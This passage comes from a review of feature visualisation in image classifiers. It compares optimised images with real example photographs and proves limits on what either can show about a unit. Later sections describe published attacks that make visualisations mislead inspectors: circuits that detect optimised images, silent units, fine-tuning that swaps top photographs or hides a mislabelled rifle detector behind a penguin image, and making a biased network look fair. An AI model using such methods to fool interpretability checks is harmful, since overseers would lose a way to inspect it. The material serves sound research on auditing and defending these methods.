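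There is some evidence that matching would be enough in the real experiments too. Colin and colleagues describe a later, automated version of the test that replaces the participants with a measure of visual similarity between images, and report that its results correlate with people's. The measure doesn't include any account of what a unit responds to. Similarity alone can therefore reproduce much of the pattern in people's scores, though this doesn't prove that people answer in the same way.

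People can also answer by elimination, using the pictures that barely activate the unit. Colin and colleagues tested this by replacing the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about it. Without elimination, accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. Elimination therefore inflates the scores, and by different amounts for different networks. It can't fully explain the advantage of real examples, though, because real examples also did better when participants saw one strongly activating picture and no weak ones.

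Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that real examples have an unfair advantage. They replied that people explain a network mainly to understand how it treats natural images, and that if synthetic images show more precisely what a unit responds to, as their supporters claim, they should help with photographs too. This reply is convincing for someone who wants to predict a unit's activity on more photographs of the same kind, but less so for someone who needs to know what happens when the usual surroundings are missing, as they might be once the network is used on new data.

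The covering experiment removed most of the benefit of matching, and real examples no longer helped people more than synthetic images did, as the objection predicts. But synthetic images didn't help more than real examples either. The pictures raised scores by only six or seven points compared with seeing no pictures, so any difference between the two kinds would have been hard to detect.

A better test would use pairs of photographs in which participants can't tell which one activates the unit more just from its similarity to the pictures they were shown. For the tennis-ball unit, one photograph could show a ball on a lawn without a dog, and the other a dog on the same lawn without a ball. A participant who thinks the unit responds to dogs would always choose wrong, one who thinks it needs both would have to guess, and one who understands that it responds to balls would always choose correctly.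 The researchers would measure the unit's activation on each photograph and keep only pairs on which the automatic similarity measure does no better than chance. Separate groups of participants would see real examples, synthetic images from current methods, both, or uninformative pictures.

If people shown real examples still did best on such pairs, matching by overall similarity could not explain their lead. If their lead disappeared while people shown synthetic images stayed well above chance, much of the original advantage would have come from matching.

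Researchers could begin without recruiting participants, because Zimmermann and colleagues published the test photographs, reference pictures and answers from the 2023 study. The researchers could run the similarity measure on every question and look only at those where it picks the wrong photograph. There may not be many such questions, and some will involve units that are hard to understand from any picture. But if people did better with real examples on these questions, that would already count against the objection.

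## Units built to deceive, and the limits of proof

The units in those studies had not been altered to mislead viewers. But a network's maker could alter a unit so that its picture shows something the unit ignores in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such units in *Don't trust your eyes*. They think this kind of sabotage would rarely be plausible in practice, but the units prove that an optimised image can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs.

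### A feather detector that draws donuts

Geirhos and colleagues started with two output units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for donuts, and added four new units. One of these, E, is a classifier that looks at the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a search. Units B and C act as gates, and A, the deceptive unit, adds their outputs:

B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F + k·E − k)

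A = B + C

The constant k must be at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B receives D − k, which is never positive, and outputs 0. C receives F + k − k and passes on the feather response. For an optimised image, E is 0, so B passes on the donut response and C outputs 0. The table uses invented activations and k = 10.

| Input | D (donut) | F (feather) | E | B | C | A |
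|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Noise at the start of a search | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Finished optimised image | 9 | 0.4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A search for whatever activates A most starts from noise, where A equals D. The search therefore follows the donut unit's gradient, and each step makes the image more like a donut. The feather unit doesn't influence the search, because C stays at zero. Feeding the finished image back into the network gives a high activation of 9, so this check doesn't expose the trick. A photograph of a donut activates A at only 0.3, which reveals that A is not a donut detector.

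The classifier can easily tell images from a search apart from photographs, because they look different at every stage. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of searches, and it classified 99.49 per cent of new images correctly. It was just as accurate when they switched off the random shifts and rotations during the search, even though this changed the optimised images substantially. Images from a diffusion model or from *VITAL* might be harder to tell from photographs, but an attacker could add them to the training data.

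When the researchers built this circuit around every output unit, each unit's picture was replaced by the picture for the unit 100 places along. InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. When they instead replaced D with a filter containing the "Mona Lisa", the search produced the painting. But the circuit leaves traces, because the network has extra parts and units D and F keep their original pictures.

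A second method, which needs no classifier, adds a silent unit to each original unit. An offset keeps the silent unit at zero for photographs but lets it respond to the much higher activations that a search can reach. With these additions, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

This method relies on optimised images activating units more strongly than photographs do. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial alterations, some photographs activated units more than the optimised images did, so Geirhos and colleagues had to let the added units respond to some photographs. This lowered accuracy from 63.92 to 63.78 per cent. The *VITAL* tests showed that even in ordinary networks, optimised images don't always activate units more strongly than photographs.

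### How unaltered networks process optimised images

Even without sabotage, a network might process an optimised image of a cat differently from a photograph of a cat. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues made ten optimised images for each of ten randomly chosen classes in an ordinary InceptionV1. They used output units because it is clear what these should respond to.

For each layer, they recorded all the activations for two images and calculated the rank correlation between them. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class (r_same), pairs from different classes (r_diff), and pairs of a photograph and an optimised image for the same class (r_opt). They then put the last of these on a scale set by the other two:

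s = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

For example, if the correlations are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, s is 0.1. A score of 1 means the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do.

The score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In the middle layers, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

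The optimised images might have scored poorly just because they are unusual. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two more photograph collections, one containing only things outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, unusual photographs of the same kind of thing were still more similar to each other than optimised images were to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process photographs, which may be too strong. Photographs of lawn mowers share grass as well as mowers, so an optimised image that correctly left out the grass would be less similar to them. The correlation also compares activations position by position, which lowers the score for an image that repeats a motif everywhere. But these effects are unlikely to explain correlations near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects. A more direct test would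 weight each activation by its contribution to the class score.

A high score would not prove that a picture correctly shows what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to grass and its picture shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture will pass. Real examples also pass automatically, whatever confounds they contain, because the network processes them as photographs. The method of Görgün and colleagues matches activations in several layers, which addresses the weakness more directly than a penalty on pixels does, but this test would partly measure what their method already optimises.

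*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports related evidence from a different test. The researchers optimised almost blank images until a model's embedding of each closely matched a target, then gradually blended each image into a real picture of the target. The similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered, which suggests that the two images had reached the same embedding in different ways. Part of the drop may come from the blending itself, though, because blending any two pictures creates unusual images.

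### Why knowing the maximum is not enough

A better search would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose it worked perfectly and gave the viewer the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations, a_max and a_min. The viewer then uses any rule they like to predict the activation g(x) for every other image x. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, whatever the rule and whatever the unit, another possible unit has the same two images and activations but satisfies

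max_x |a(x) − g(x)| ≥ (a_max − a_min)/2

where a(x) is that other unit's true activation. A viewer who ignored the images and always guessed halfway between a_min and a_max would never do worse than this. The proof assumes only that pixels and activations stay within fixed limits. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that training minimised the network's average error, doesn't improve the guarantee.

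We can see why by comparing the edge detector with a unit that responds to how bright the right strip is and another that responds to how dark the left strip is.

| Unit | Black left, white right | White left, black right | All white | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness of right strip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Darkness of left strip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three units reach their maximum on the first image and their minimum on the second. On an all-white image, one unit gives 1 and the others give 0, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the viewer has no guarantee of predicting even whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

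Stronger assumptions can help, but few are strong enough. If the input is a single number and the activation changes along a straight line, two points determine the line. With two inputs, two points are no longer enough, as the brightness and darkness units show. A known limit on how quickly the activation can change gives a partial guarantee. Suppose the highest activation is 1, and changing every pixel by up to 0.1 can change the activation by no more than 0.2. Then any image whose pixels are all within 0.2 of those in the highest-activating image has an activation of at least 0.6. Ordinary networks are far more sensitive than this, as the static from the plain search shows.

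### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem rules out a guarantee that predictions will be correct, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. In the two-photograph test, people shown synthetic images did better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, because their way of reading the images may suit many units in trained networks, even though for each such unit, another possible unit has the same images and would mislead them. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the question of how often training produces misleading units.

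A real search can also provide more information than the theorem assumes. Several runs would distinguish the edge detector from the unit that responds to the brightness of the right strip. The left strip would turn black every time for the edge detector, but for the other unit it would keep its starting noise, which differs between runs. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theorem extends to methods that show several images, as long as many different units could have produced them.

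They also tested whether simpler units are easier to understand, using 84 InceptionV1 units and people's scores from the 2023 study of nine networks. For each unit, they started searches from photographs that activated it strongly and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search (a correlation of −0.36), but the straightness of the whole search was unrelated to the scores. This is weak evidence that designing networks with more linear units could make their pictures more reliable.

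Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it. The theorem doesn't count against this exploratory use.

### Why real examples leave a gap too

Photographs with recorded activations don't determine how a unit will respond to other images. Suppose someone adds a second response to the edge detector:

a′(x) = a(x) + 10·ReLU(R − 0.9)

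Here R is the brightness of the right strip. In the street photographs, the wall's brightness never exceeds 0.8, so the new term is always zero. Every activation stays the same, and so would the grid of examples, however many of these photographs it contained. But for a freshly painted wall with a brightness of 1, the new unit gives 1 and the original gives 0. The optimised image would still be black on the left and white on the right, although its activation would rise from 1 to 2.

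The same construction works for any finite set of photographs. A network can include an extra response that is zero for every image in the set and large for some image outside it. This doesn't require an attacker, since training on those photographs wouldn't penalize such a response.

If a unit behaves as expected on all 3,000 photographs in a random sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of exceptions among photographs from the same source is below 0.1 per cent. This limit doesn't apply to photographs from a different source, such as another street. The nine photographs with the highest activations can't support a similar claim, because they aren't a random sample.

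### Attacks that replace the top photographs

An attacker can also change which photographs appear in the grid. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) continued training AlexNet, an early image classifier, to lower each channel's activations on its top ten photographs while keeping the network's outputs close to the originals. They did this for every channel in a layer at once, since an attacker can hide a single channel by setting its weights to zero. Other photographs took the top places, and the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

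In another version, they raised the activations for goldfish photographs, which then filled some or all of the top ten places for many channels. But judging by the average rank correlation, about 83 per cent of all pairs of photographs kept their order. Sampling from the whole activation range would therefore have shown much of the original behaviour that was missing from the top ten.

The optimised images hardly changed. One still suggested cats, although most of the channel's top photographs now showed goldfish. Someone who compared the two would have noticed the conflict. The goldfish photographs did activate the altered channel, but they were a very incomplete guide to a channel whose behaviour had changed only in part.

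Nanfack and colleagues also used this approach to make a biased network look fairer to anyone inspecting its units' top photographs. They altered 200 units related to people to respond more similarly to two gender groups. For one unit, the gender balance of the top 30 photographs nearly doubled, but the network's decisions stayed almost as biased as before. The gap between the groups in how often it recognised baseball players fell from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

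### Attacks that replace the optimised image

Fine-tuning can also change the optimised image without adding the extra parts of a fooling circuit. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a network to change one unit's response to the unnatural images that a search passes through, while keeping the network's activations on photographs close to their original values. The unit's activation then rises steadily from the usual starting noise towards a target image, so the search ends near the target.

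Researchers altered a ResNet-50 to make the generated picture for its "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The picture showed the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole composition. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent, and the unit still distinguished wolf spiders from other things. Putting more weight on the manipulation lowered accuracy further, to 52 per cent in one case, without making the picture much more like the target.

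In a second example, they trained a CLIP-based weapon detector on data that wrongly labelled assault rifles as harmless. Optimising an image for the model's "assault rifle" feature would normally have helped an inspector find the fault. After the attack, the image showed a penguin, although the model still classified every assault rifle as harmless and the feature still detected rifles.

Bareeva and colleagues propose checking the photographs that activate the unit most, which the attack is designed to leave unchanged. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the attack, and none of the top 100 afterwards showed a penguin of the target species. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same. Only one photograph in the top 100 after the attack showed a Dalmatian, but it ranked first, so someone who looked only at that photograph would have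 taken it as confirmation of the false picture. The researchers add that their check relies on labelled test photographs and may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of images.

Geirhos and colleagues tried starting the search from a photograph instead of noise, which might avoid the gradients prepared to mislead it, but the silent units still produced nearly identical pictures.

### Attacks that change both

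Comparing optimised images with top photographs catches attacks that change only one of them, so Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, developed ProxPulse, which changes both. It raises a unit's activation for chosen photographs and for everything close to them, so both the optimisation and the ranking of photographs lead to those images. In AlexNet, this completely replaced both kinds of picture. Even when the two agree, then, neither necessarily shows what the unit mainly responds to.

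As tested, the attack would have been easy to notice, because most channels in a layer ended up with the same pictures. Bareeva and colleagues also object that ProxPulse preserves the network's performance but isn't explicitly designed to preserve its internal activations. The attack may therefore have changed how the network works, in which case the new pictures would be partly correct. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the overall ranking of photographs changed fairly little, so lower-ranked photographs would still have given some idea of what the channels originally responded to.
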